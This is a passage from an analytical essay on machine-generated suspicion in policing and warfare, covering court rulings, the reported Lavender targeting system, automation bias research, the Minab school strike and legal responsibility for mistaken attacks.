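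The Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) explains that the laws were broad enough to allow self-learning systems and searches for "mere statistical anomalies". The court considers an analysis more intrusive when the links the software makes are harder to retrace. It also points out that police could wrongly suspect innocent people because their data happened to be in the system. The court did not ban such analysis, and let Hesse continue for a few months under stricter conditions. Police had to explain in writing in each case why the conditions were met and why the chosen data were suitable. The judgment itself, the court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), leaves open whether existing procedural safeguards are good enough for self-learning systems.

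Both courts required more than an explanation of the calculation. The EU's requirement of fixed criteria makes the calculation easier to explain, but the individual check and the duty to weigh favourable evidence concern the evidence about one person. The German court required an identifiable danger, so an anomaly could not by itself justify a serious intrusion, however well the police could explain the score.

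Neither ruling governs attacks in war. The EU judgment interprets a directive on passenger data, and the German one applies the country's constitution to the powers of two state police forces. A match leads to further checks, and the person affected may later be able to challenge them in court. The rulings are still a useful comparison because they show that judges can demand reasons for a computer-generated suspicion without asking to read every line of code. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes an EU case over a much smaller matter, in which a woman could not get a phone contract costing 10 euros a month because she failed an automated credit check.

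### Tested reliability in place of reasons

Gerards doubts that profiling by people would produce fewer errors than machine learning or be more transparent. Defenders of behavioural targeting can go further and argue that a system with a good enough record doesn't need to give reasons. They can point to research, cited by Doshi-Velez and colleagues, showing that people are notoriously inaccurate when they explain their own decisions afterwards. An officer might sincerely say that a man was targeted because he looked nervous, when the officer had acted on the man's clothes. If a program that can't explain its choices kills fewer civilians than that officer, requiring explanations could lead to more civilian deaths.

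Ordinary institutions sometimes accept decisions without an explanation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that new doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues but experienced doctors do not, because they are less likely to make mistakes and their time is more valuable. Under American product liability law, someone injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without anyone asking how the manufacturer chose the design.

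These comparisons support less than they seem to. An experienced doctor has a record of years of patients who recovered or did not, and can still be asked for reasons when something goes wrong. Product liability compensates the victim without explaining what happened, so it covers only one part of accountability, and only if the manufacturer can be identified and made to pay. Doshi-Velez and colleagues themselves think people are owed an explanation when a decision affects others, there is reason to suspect an error, and finding it would be useful. The killing of a nurse plainly meets the first two conditions, and finding the error could at least prevent it from happening again.

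A good track record can replace much of the explanation of how a score is calculated. If a score has proved right in 95 out of 100 well-checked cases, a commander has grounds to take it seriously without knowing how it works. But that rate, like any group rate, is weaker evidence about one person than about the group, and it cannot replace the justification for targeting that person. Even if a program identified people who finance an armed group with perfect accuracy, on Heller's reading of the law, financing the group would not make them lawful targets.

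Explanations also reveal faults that a test can miss. Kauffmann and colleagues needed them to discover that a model was matching the writing on chest X-rays, and *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found that every detector it studied was sometimes right for the wrong reasons. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the defence company HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, gives a military example. Software on a submarine cannot classify a vessel as civilian or military. A heatmap shows the operator that the software gave weight to a harpoon on a fishing boat, and the operator sees the mistake. The example is an illustration, not a trial, and the image classifier is supervised. The operator can correct it because everybody knows what a warship is. Under the Pentagon's principles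 for military AI, which the paper summarises, systems should be both traceable and reliable, so neither quality is a substitute for the other.

A better objection to relying on explanations is that they can mislead people about who is responsible. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, start from the idea that we blame people for acting on bad reasons. If software appears to give its reasons, people may start to blame the software and overlook its developers. Lima and colleagues cite experiments in which people blamed algorithms for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. They claim only that explanations may make this worse, not that explanations alone cause it.

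They also worry that explanations make the people affected seem to be in control. They favour models that people can understand directly, and regulation that stops developers from hiding behind an explanation. "With two fewer SIM changes she would not have been flagged" is correct, but it sounds as though Amina could have saved herself. It leaves out the person who decided to count SIM changes, the analyst who named the courier group and the officer who treated the name as evidence. A more honest explanation for a targeting system would list those human decisions next to the features.

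### What a test would have to show

An army that wanted to rely on testing would first need a claim to test. The claim that someone "belongs to group four" cannot be wrong in any useful way, so the army would need one that an independent team could investigate, such as that the person "has a lasting role in the fighting". It would then be checking the groups against labels, even if it had found them without labels.

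The team would then take a random sample of the people flagged and use sources other than their phones to establish whether each was a fighter or a civilian. If 5% of all flagged people were civilians, the chance of finding none among $n$ of them would be $0.95^n$, which drops below 5% at $n = 59$. So if all 59 people in a sample turned out to be fighters, the team could say with 95% confidence that fewer than one flag in twenty is wrong. If it found one civilian, it would need a sample of 93 to show the same thing. To show that fewer than one flag in a hundred is wrong, it would need 299 people without a single error, whereas the NSA had seven known couriers.

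An overall figure could still miss errors concentrated in a small group. If aid workers are one in fifty of those flagged, a sample of 59 will probably contain one or none, and the system could pass the test while being wrong about every aid worker it flags. The army would have to sample aid workers, journalists and traders separately. It could hardly measure how many of the couriers it hopes to find are missed by the system, because couriers are so rare. If one phone in 55,000 belongs to a courier, investigators would have to check about 55,000 phones at random to expect to find one.

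A pass also wouldn't last. In Ozechi's experiment, a standard measure of how well the fixed detector found fraud fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over the four later periods, although he found no sign that the link between the features and fraud had changed. People had simply begun to spend differently. Wartime displacement would be a bigger change, so the army would have to repeat the test before relying on the old result.

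## Does approval by a human close the gap?

An army that has not run such tests can still cite another safeguard, that an officer must approve every target. In principle, this could meet most of the objections so far, because the officer could find out why Amina goes to the market town, ask for evidence about her in particular and explain the decision afterwards. But the file would show the same approval if the officer had only glanced at a screen and clicked. The best-documented dispute over how carefully officers checked targets concerns Lavender, the Israeli system that reportedly rated residents of Gaza.

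### What the officers said and what the military replied

The dispute began in April 2024 with Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’*, a report for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. They said that Lavender used mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to rate almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the features of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and looked for those features in everybody else. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) reported the same testimony, which Abraham had shared with the newspaper before publication, so it adds little independent confirmation.

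Israeli officers had already described something similar in less hostile settings. In his 2021 book, Sariel suggests features that could raise a person's rating, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. People would choose the features at first, and the machine would later find its own. In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's data science centre, identified only as "Col. Yoav", gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University about software that ranks people by how closely they resemble known militants. According to Abraham, who obtained a recording, the colonel said the army had first used the software in May 2021 and had used it to find commanders of Hamas missile squads. He added that officers set the threshold and that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions".

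In a question-and-answer document on the military's digital tools in Gaza, Human Rights Watch inferred from the lecture that the tool relies on positive-unlabelled learning, the same family of methods as SKYNET. It also concluded that the tool is either Lavender or something built on the same technology. However, Abraham writes that the army developed Lavender for the current war, so the lecture may describe a predecessor.

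If the inference is right, the choice of known members matters a great deal. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the army did not know who Hamas's junior operatives were, because it had not routinely tracked them before the war. Its examples were presumably weighted towards people it had tracked, who may have used their phones differently from the junior operatives it was now looking for. None of the accounts mentions clustering. The known militants are labels, and if Lavender has an unsupervised step, it is most likely in the discovery of new features.

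In a full reply on its website, the Israel Defense Forces said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a system or a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It denied using AI that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one.

| | Officers who spoke to Abraham | Israeli officers before the war | The military's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
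| What the software does | Rates people from 1 to 100 | Ranks people by likeness to known militants | Cross-references intelligence |
| Status of its output | In practice, a list of people to attack | A ranking with a threshold | Information for analysts |
| What a person does | Checks that the target is male | Takes the decision | Examines each target independently |

The denial is hard to reconcile with the lecture. Both could be true if the military means that its software only ranks people and an analyst does the identifying, or if it had stopped using the tool the colonel described. The military gave neither explanation. In the version of its reply that the Guardian printed, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the military also called some of the claims "baseless in fact" without saying which.

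The military and the officers Abraham interviewed contradict each other less than they seem to about human review. The military said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful. The officers described what they did in practice, and both accounts could be true if the army ignored its directives. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) also finds the accounts at least partly compatible, because both describe software gathering information on possible targets. They disagree about what happened after that. Nobody outside the military can settle the disagreement without records of individual decisions, and Human Rights Watch says it could not document when or where the army used these tools.

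### How twenty seconds came to be enough

According to the officers, the army made the most important decision before it scored anyone. In earlier wars, "human target" meant a senior commander whom the army could kill at home with civilians nearby. Staff had to cross-check the evidence of the man's role, find his address and know when he was there. Officers told The Guardian that a legal adviser then signed off. After Hamas killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a human target, whatever his rank. The number of human targets grew from a few dozen to tens of thousands, too many for the old procedure.

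About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had picked. They judged about 90% of the picks correct, and the army approved Lavender for general use. From then on, the sources said, officers did not have to look at the raw intelligence or ask why the software had chosen someone. Four of the six sources told Abraham that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak.

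B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person and did dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice, because the armed wings have no women and a woman on the list had to be a mistake. This check would have taken Amina off the list, but not her brother if he had been using her phone that week. B. said most of Lavender's errors were of this kind, in which a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man.

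Suppose Lavender marks 100 people, ten of them by mistake, and two of those ten are women. The check removes the two women and leaves 98 people, eight of them marked by mistake. The error rate falls from 10% to 8.2%, and an officer has now approved each of the eight remaining mistakes.

B. said that on days without enough targets above the usual rating, the army lowered the threshold and attacked people with lower ratings, while commanders shouted for more targets. When the definition of an operative was loose, the software flagged police officers and civil defence workers, who do rescue work. Someone who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data also included civil defence workers. Including them puts other people at risk too, because the software learns to look for anyone who communicates like them.

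Once the army had a name, it used other software to track the person. One program, "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert when a marked person entered the family home, and the army usually attacked there, often at night. An officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. He told Abraham, "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made."

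That remark indicates where people used their judgement. They decided that rank no longer mattered, who counted as an operative, where to set the threshold and how many names to track. Any of those decisions could affect thousands of lives at once. Approving a single name, the step that "human in the loop" brings to mind, was probably the least consequential human act in the process.

The testimony is somewhat inconsistent. One officer said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Yet the sources date the general approval of Lavender to about two weeks into the war, and another officer said that a few weeks later the army was tracking everyone it had marked. This makes it hard to tell how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked. The 20-second figure comes from B.'s description of his own work, and other officers may have taken longer.

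### Ten per cent of 37,000

An error rate of 10% among 37,000 marked people would mean 3,700 mistakes. Several writers have combined these figures, including one for the Lieber Institute at West Point, who concluded that thousands of civilians may have been misidentified. However, both figures should be interpreted cautiously.

Sampling error is the smallest problem. If 30 of the 300 people sampled were listed by mistake, a 95% interval for the error rate would run from about 7% to 14%, or about 2,600 to 5,100 people on the full list.

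A change in the threshold could matter more. Suppose staff drew their sample when the list had 20,000 names, and the army later lowered the threshold and added 17,000 people with weaker ratings. If three in ten of those added were wrong, the full list would contain 2,000 + 5,100 = 7,100 mistakes, almost twice the headline figure. It is unclear from the sources whether the sample and the peak of 37,000 used the same threshold.

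It is also unclear what counted as correct. Abraham first describes the 90% as accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", but later says that the other 10% were not members of its military wing. A clerk or a police officer could meet the first definition but not the second. The size of the list gives some reason to suspect that the 90% measured only affiliation. If 90% of the people listed were fighters, the list contained 33,300 of them. The Guardian reports that before the war Israel and the United States put Hamas's military wing at about 25,000 to 30,000 people. Lavender would have had to find all of them, plus between 3,300 and 8,300 members of Islamic Jihad. The estimates may have been too low, but it seems more likely that many people marked "correctly" were not fighters.

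Even so, the reported rate would describe a fairly selective detector. If 3,700 of the roughly 2.27 million people who were not fighters ended up on the list, the false alarm rate was 0.16%, about the same as the 0.18% of SKYNET's first random forest. The proportion of wrong names on Lavender's list is much lower because the base rate was far higher, at about one fighter in 70 residents. (If the software in effect considered only adult men, the false alarm rate among them was several times higher.)

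Finally, the figure of 3,700 includes people whom the army may never have attacked and leaves out everyone who was at home with a target, so it does not estimate civilian deaths. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army permitted strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant. One of them gave the example of a house with one Hamas member and ten others. If 100 such strikes each killed 11 people, and 10% of the targets were misidentified, 1,100 people would die, 90 of them Hamas members. A reviewer who caught every mistaken identity would prevent ten strikes and save 110 people, but 900 civilians would still die in the strikes on correctly identified men.

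The IDF said it assesses the expected harm to civilians for each strike and does not attack when that harm would be excessive. It also said, in a Washington Post article that the NZ Herald republished, that its tools had, "if anything", reduced collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate. Even if each strike killed fewer civilians, the total number killed could still rise if the tools made many more strikes possible. To test the claim, an outsider would need the number of strikes and the deaths from each, with and without the software.

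### Why people agree with machines

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's output too much, even when other information contradicts it. It leads people to overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it, or to take the wrong action because the software recommended it.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer that gave usually reliable prompts and some without. Students with the computer missed 41% of the events it failed to report, compared with 3% for students without it. When the computer prompted an action that accurate instruments showed to be wrong, students took it about 65% of the time.

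Experts do better, but by less than one might hope. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
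|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced group of these doctors were wrong more than half the time when the software was wrong, although they could see the scan themselves and had no commander pressing them for results.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, offers a closer comparison to targeting. Volunteers in a simulated drone mission saw a quick series of pictures with symbols marking enemies and civilians. They then had to recall which symbol had appeared with one of the pictures and decide whether to fire. A robot gave its opinion, and they could change their minds. The robot disagreed at random, but people reversed their decision in most of those cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The comparison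 is limited because the volunteers were not soldiers and the task deliberately left them unsure of what they had seen, although officers with 20 seconds and no file to consult would also be unsure.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. People who knew nothing about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. Training reviewers in how the software fails might therefore help, if it goes beyond a short introduction.

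Psychology is not the main explanation for officers' deference to Lavender, though. Abraham's sources said they had to treat the software's output more or less as an order. An officer who approves a name because the rules demand no more is following procedure, and a course on automation bias won't change the procedure. It is also rational to defer to a program that is right nine times in ten when the only other evidence is a man's voice, because a reviewer who overruled it on a hunch would usually be wrong.

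B. gave the strongest defence of relying on the machine. He trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October. A grieving analyst may indeed be too quick to see guilt, but using a program helps only if people leave its settings alone. In B.'s own account, angry and impatient commanders demanded more targets and the threshold came down, so their mood still influenced who was on the list.

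### What a reviewer needs in order to refuse

A reviewer's approval is a real decision only if the reviewer can refuse and would sometimes have grounds to.

| The reviewer needs | Purpose | What Abraham's sources described |
|---|---|---|
| Time | To read the file and look for other explanations | About 20 seconds |
| Raw evidence | To see what the score rests on | No duty to examine it |
| An independent source | To catch errors in the data behind the score | A voice on the phone |
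| Authority to refuse | To act on a doubt | An output to treat as an order, and pressure for more targets |

Time was scarce, but the army had some choice about how long each check took. Checking 37,000 people takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each. At 20 minutes each, it takes about 12,300 hours, or just under four weeks for sixty officers working eight-hour shifts. Even 20 minutes may not be enough to establish a stranger's role in an armed group, and the delay would have put the army at a military disadvantage. One of Abraham's sources defended the short check by saying that verifying a junior militant was not worth an officer's time. That is a judgement about priorities, which a commander could be asked to justify.

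A reviewer who sees the raw evidence can catch mistakes that a score hides. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that Israeli officers had caught software mistaking a list of about 1,000 school students due to sit an exam for a list of possible militants. Anyone who opened the document and could read Arabic might have noticed the error, which a rating of 85 alone would not have revealed.

A reviewer needs an independent source because some errors are in the evidence itself. If a fighter gives his phone to his brother, the phone's history still looks like a fighter's. A careful officer could study the calls for an hour and become more confident that the brother is a fighter. A photograph, an informant or a neighbour could reveal the error, because none of them depends on who was carrying the phone. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* reports no sign of a process for correcting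 Lavender's model while it was in use. If there was none, a reviewer who found such an error could remove one name but not stop the software from repeating it.

A reviewer with authority to refuse targets will shorten the target list, which helps explain why a force under pressure might withhold that authority. Suppose a reviewer with enough time and evidence examines 100 marked people, 90 of them fighters. The reviewer recognises seven of the ten mistakes but also rejects nine of the fighters. That leaves 84 people, three of them mistakes, so the error rate falls from 10% to 3.6%. But the commander has lost 16 targets, more than half of them genuine, and is likely to see the reviewer as a problem if superiors count targets.

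Human Rights Watch's news release *Gaza* recommends that no targeting decision rest solely on a machine-learning tool's recommendation. The Israeli military already complies on paper. An intelligence official told the Post that an officer must sign off on any recommendation from its big data systems. But an officer can satisfy such a rule by signing without any of the four things in the table, so the rule would have to specify what the officer must see and how long the check should take.

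The simplest way for an army to check whether its officers are properly reviewing names is to measure how often they refuse one. If one name in ten is wrong, the chance that 100 names are all correct is about one in 38,000, so an officer who has approved 100 without a refusal has almost certainly approved some mistakes. A low refusal rate is harder to interpret if someone else has already removed the weak cases. Airports use a better test, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of ordinary bags to see whether the screeners notice. An army could similarly add the files of people it knows to be civilians to the queue, give them high scores, and count how many its officers approve. A supervisor would then withdraw those files before anyone acts on them.

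### The school in Minab

US targeting in the war against Iran raises the same question about approval, but mostly for places and objects. Public accounts do not suggest that the United States chose its targets there by sorting the population by behaviour. It used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's intelligence and command platform, which is a later product than the video-analysis models that reached Somalia in 2017.

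The war began on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that with Maven's help, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets, including Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. By the end of the first month the total was 13,000, or about one every three and a half minutes. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely done what it was programmed to do, and that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up.

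The rate of attack does not show how long anyone spent checking each target, because planners can prepare a list over years and attack everything on it in a day, and many teams can work at once. But the entries on a prepared list go out of date, as Sariel warned, so an approval that was sound when someone gave it may no longer be sound when the attack happens.

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. The reported death toll ranges from 150 to 175. Frankel (2026) reported for the Associated Press on 1 July, in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, that the cause was still unclear to the public. A week later, CNN reported that US military personnel had ignored warnings that information in the target database was old, according to a Greek summary by Σγούρδου (2026), *Το φονικό «λάθος»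 στη Μινάμπ με τις 168 νεκρές μαθήτριες*.

Bloomberg published the fullest account of the cause in September, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the findings as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. The cuts had hit the office responsible for protecting civilians, and the military had relied on software for work that used to take analysts hours. A summary of the same investigation in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026), also lists old intelligence, late updates to the imagery and excessive trust in AI.

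These findings don't fully support Erfan's headline. AI was one of several causes, and the others would have endangered the school even if analysts had done all the work by hand. The reliance on software still mattered, because analysts no longer spent the hours in which they could have noticed that the information was old. Lewis and Ilachinski proposed an alert for changes to a site since planners assessed it, but such an alert can't help if nobody has taken new pictures.

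Minab also shows that information, one of the reviewer's four needs, is not enough without the rest. If CNN's report is right, someone knew the data were old, and the attack went ahead anyway. People may have been too busy to act on the warnings, lacked the authority to stop the strike, or thought the warnings unimportant. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, and only the first is mainly about speed.

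CNN reported in July that the Pentagon had still not begun the final phase of its investigation into the strike, according to a summary by Russian state media, Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026). President Trump had publicly blamed Iran long before the review was complete.

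## Who answers when the wrong person is attacked?

The Pentagon could finish its investigation of the Minab strike and name the people at fault. But some philosophers think that once a machine has learned from data, there may be nobody it would be fair to blame, even after an honest and complete investigation.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named this problem in a 2004 article, *The responsibility gap*. When a machine injures someone, we normally blame the operator for misusing it or the manufacturer for building it badly. Both judgements assume that the person had control, meaning that they could predict the machine's behaviour well enough and could have changed it. Matthias argued that this assumption fails for some learning machines, because they keep changing in use and their behaviour comes to depend on situations that nobody chose or foresaw. He thought society would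 have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007), about weapons that choose their own targets. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could make mistakes, and they cannot control what it learns. The commanding officer sends it into action but does not decide whom it kills. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using these weapons would be wrong.

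Daniel Tigard disagrees in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He sees responsibility as a practice that people adapt to new kinds of agents and situations, so he treats a puzzling case as a reason to adapt the practice rather than proof that it has failed.

Another reply separates blame from duty. Devitt (2022), writing about civilian deaths caused by teams of people and AI, uses a list of five kinds of responsibility from a declaration by AI ethicists. Someone can be responsible for an event by causing it, by being morally answerable for it, by being legally liable, by having had the job of preventing it, or by being a trustworthy person or organisation. Someone can be responsible in one of these senses but not another. An officer whose job was to check the data can be asked why nobody did, even if it would be unfair to blame that officer for a death.

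Devitt also argues that people can be blamed only if their action was faulty and a significant cause of the harm, and if they understood the situation, acted freely and were able to intervene. Ignorance excuses people unless they caused it themselves. That exception answers much of Matthias's argument, because an officer who adopts a system knowing that nobody can predict its mistakes has chosen to be ignorant of them.

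Sparrow could answer that such an officer is guilty of taking a gamble, not of Amina's death. But courts punish a dangerous driver who kills someone more heavily than one who is lucky enough to hit nobody, and most people accept that. Sparrow's argument is also weaker against decision support systems than against the weapons he had in mind, because with decision support an officer formally chooses each target. The difficulty with these systems is more often that many people each contributed a little to the mistake.

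### A category that nobody wrote

Clustering doesn't create the unpredictability that worried Matthias. Once k-means has finished, the group centres stay fixed until somebody runs it again. The model builder can therefore work out exactly which group any phone will join, but not whether the people in a group have anything important in common.

With supervised learning, an investigator can look for the person who defined the class. One of Yuval Abraham's sources said that the examples used to train Lavender included civil defence workers. If so, somebody decided to count them as militants, and an investigator could ask who made that decision and show why it was wrong.

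Nobody made a comparable decision about group four. The model builder can say that the program was set to produce six groups and nobody claimed the fourth contained couriers. The analyst who called it the "courier group" can say that the name was only a working title. The officer who approved an attack can say that the name came from the analysts. All three could be telling the truth, yet the army would have killed people for being couriers when nobody had claimed that they were.

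This gap is real, but the army could use the software and still avoid it. At some point a person first treated membership of group four as evidence against someone, and the army could have required that person to say so in writing. If it kept no record, Amina's family would get no answer, much as they would in Matthias's case, but here headquarters could have prevented that by ordering that a record be kept.

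### One mistake, five people

The following invented case shows how the responsibility can spread. Assume that the couriers of a certain armed group are lawful targets.

In March the phone tower beside Amina's hospital fails, and for three weeks the night staff's phones connect to a tower next to a depot that the armed group uses. A data collector in army intelligence notes the fault in a maintenance log. A model builder runs k-means on the city's phone records, notices three known couriers among the 900 phones in group four, and names it the courier group. A threshold setter sends the 200 phones nearest the group's centre for review. Staff check 50 of them and find that five belong to civilians. Later, when commanders want more targets, the threshold setter extends the list to 500 phones without another check. Amina's phone is number 340. A reviewer spends two minutes on her file, which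 contains a score, the words "courier group" and her apparent visits to the depot, and approves it. The commander, who has heard that one name in ten is wrong, orders the strike that kills her.

| Person | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Data collector | The tower had failed | Attached a warning to the records |
| Model builder | The group's name was based on three phones out of 900 | Tested the name against other evidence |
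| Threshold setter | The 300 added phones were weaker matches, and nobody had checked them | Checked a sample of them first |
| Reviewer | A score, a name and a location | Asked for evidence from outside the phone network |
| Commander | An error rate measured on the shorter list | Asked whether it still applied, and allowed more time |

None of the five knew that Amina was a nurse. But if the reviewer had known what the collector and the model builder knew, almost nothing in her file would have counted against her. The political scientist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials in 1980, called this kind of situation the problem of many hands.

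If 40% of the 300 added phones belong to civilians, the full list of 500 contains about 20 + 120 = 140 civilians, or 28%. After checking a small sample, the threshold setter would have been almost certain that the list included many civilians, without knowing who any of them were. The reviewer approved one particular woman but knew nothing about the rate. Laws that punish intentional killing generally look for one person who both chose the victim and knew what was wrong with the choice, but here the reviewer made the choice and the threshold setter had the knowledge.

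### What the law requires of each

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting. An honest mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent. Each of the five people could say they took Amina for a courier or did not know about her, so a conviction for this one strike is very unlikely.

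The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a broader standard in *Prosecutor v. Galić*, its 2003 judgment on the siege of Sarajevo. It held that recklessness about whether the victims are civilians can be enough for a conviction, but negligence cannot. Under that standard, the threshold setter would run some risk of conviction, and a much greater risk after seeing a sample with 40% civilians and extending the list anyway. Military law can also punish lesser faults. American service members, for example, can be convicted of dereliction of duty for neglecting a task, which might cover a collector who was supposed to report problems in the data and didn't.

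Command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes by forces under their effective control. The Rome Statute requires that the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent them or have them investigated. This does not help much in Amina's case, because if none of the four subordinates committed a crime, the commander had no crime to prevent. But if word of Amina's death reaches headquarters and the commander keeps using the same list, any later mistakes look reckless on the commander's part.

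State responsibility fits this situation best. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state is responsible when its organs, including its armed forces, breach one of its international obligations, even if no individual is guilty. Additional Protocol I also makes a state liable to pay compensation, where the case demands it, for violations by members of its armed forces.

Amina's family would still have to show a breach, and an army that kills a civilian by mistake has not necessarily committed one. The most promising argument concerns the duty to verify targets. Aurel Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, divides that duty into four tasks in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). An attacker has to gather information about the target, assess its reliability, determine the target's legal status, and confirm that the information describes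 the person about to be attacked. Sari stresses that the duty concerns the specific person, not a category. He points out that deciding rocket launchers are lawful targets doesn't settle whether the vehicle on the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

On that reading, membership of group four could never be enough. The army also failed at the second task, since it had a record that the tower data were wrong and did not use it. Passing on a note from a maintenance log was surely feasible. Amina's family therefore has a good legal argument, but almost nowhere to bring it. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2012, in a case between Germany and Italy, that states are generally immune in each other's courts, even over serious violations by their armed forces. The family would probably need their own government to take up the claim, or a court in the attacking country willing to hear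 it.

Prosecutors and journalists may then turn to the reviewer, whose name is on the approval. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Devitt expects society to punish operators in this way and largely spare the people who create and maintain the systems. She draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who distinguishes genuine accidents from deaths that an army's rules and procedures regularly produce, and argues that armies tend to treat the second kind as accidents. Amina's death is of the second kind, because any army that extends a list without checking the new names will kill people like her, whoever the reviewer is.

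### Two journalists go to court

Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera journalist whose phone scored highly in SKYNET, sued the US government in March 2017 with another reporter, Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American citizen who covered rebel groups in Syria. Both believed they were on what they called the Kill List, of people the United States had approved for killing. They asked to be taken off the list and did not seek money. Failing that, they wanted to be told of the accusation, shown the evidence and given a chance to respond, according to the complaint in *Zaidan v. Trump*, available on Justia.

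Kareem based his case on five explosions in the summer of 2016. Two hit the office where he worked. Another hit a spot he had just left to look at some destroyed houses. A fourth destroyed a vehicle belonging to his news organisation and flipped the one he was sitting in. The last went off a few yards from his car.

In June 2018, Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on the government's first request to dismiss *Zaidan v. Trump*. The government argued that Zaidan could not rely on a leaked document that it said was classified. She let him use it but found that he lacked standing, which in American law requires a concrete injury that a court could put right. Even if SKYNET had listed him as a potential terrorist, he had not identified anyone on that list whom the United States had attacked, so it was speculation that he was also on a list of targets.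 He did not appeal.

The ruling follows established law, and nothing in the leaked SKYNET slides contradicts it. But Zaidan could hardly have supplied the missing link, because the government keeps its targets and the evidence against them secret.

Collyer let Kareem continue with three of his six claims, including the claim that the government owed him a hearing. She dismissed the other three, about whether putting him on a list was arbitrary or unlawful, as political questions that courts do not decide. She also recalled that another judge, in an earlier case, had asked why an American official needs a court's approval to wiretap a US citizen abroad when, according to the government, no court could examine a decision to kill one.

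The two sides then negotiated for two months. The government offered to read a written statement from Kareem, in case it had decided to target him or was considering it. He declined and asked to see what information the government already had, so that he could rebut it. Refusing may have been a tactical mistake, but it is hard to write a useful defence against an unknown accusation. He would not have known whether to explain his interviews, his travel or a borrowed phone.

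The government then invoked the state secrets privilege, which allows it to withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. Officials told the court that confirming whether someone is a target would help that person escape. Collyer (2019) accepted the claim of privilege in *Zaidan v. Trump* and dismissed the case that September. She called Kareem's need for the information "unquestionably strong", but no need can outweigh the privilege once the government has properly established it. She acknowledged that Kareem would have been better protected as a defendant. If the United States had prosecuted him for terrorism, it would have had to disclose any secret evidence material to his defence, with safeguards, or drop the charges.

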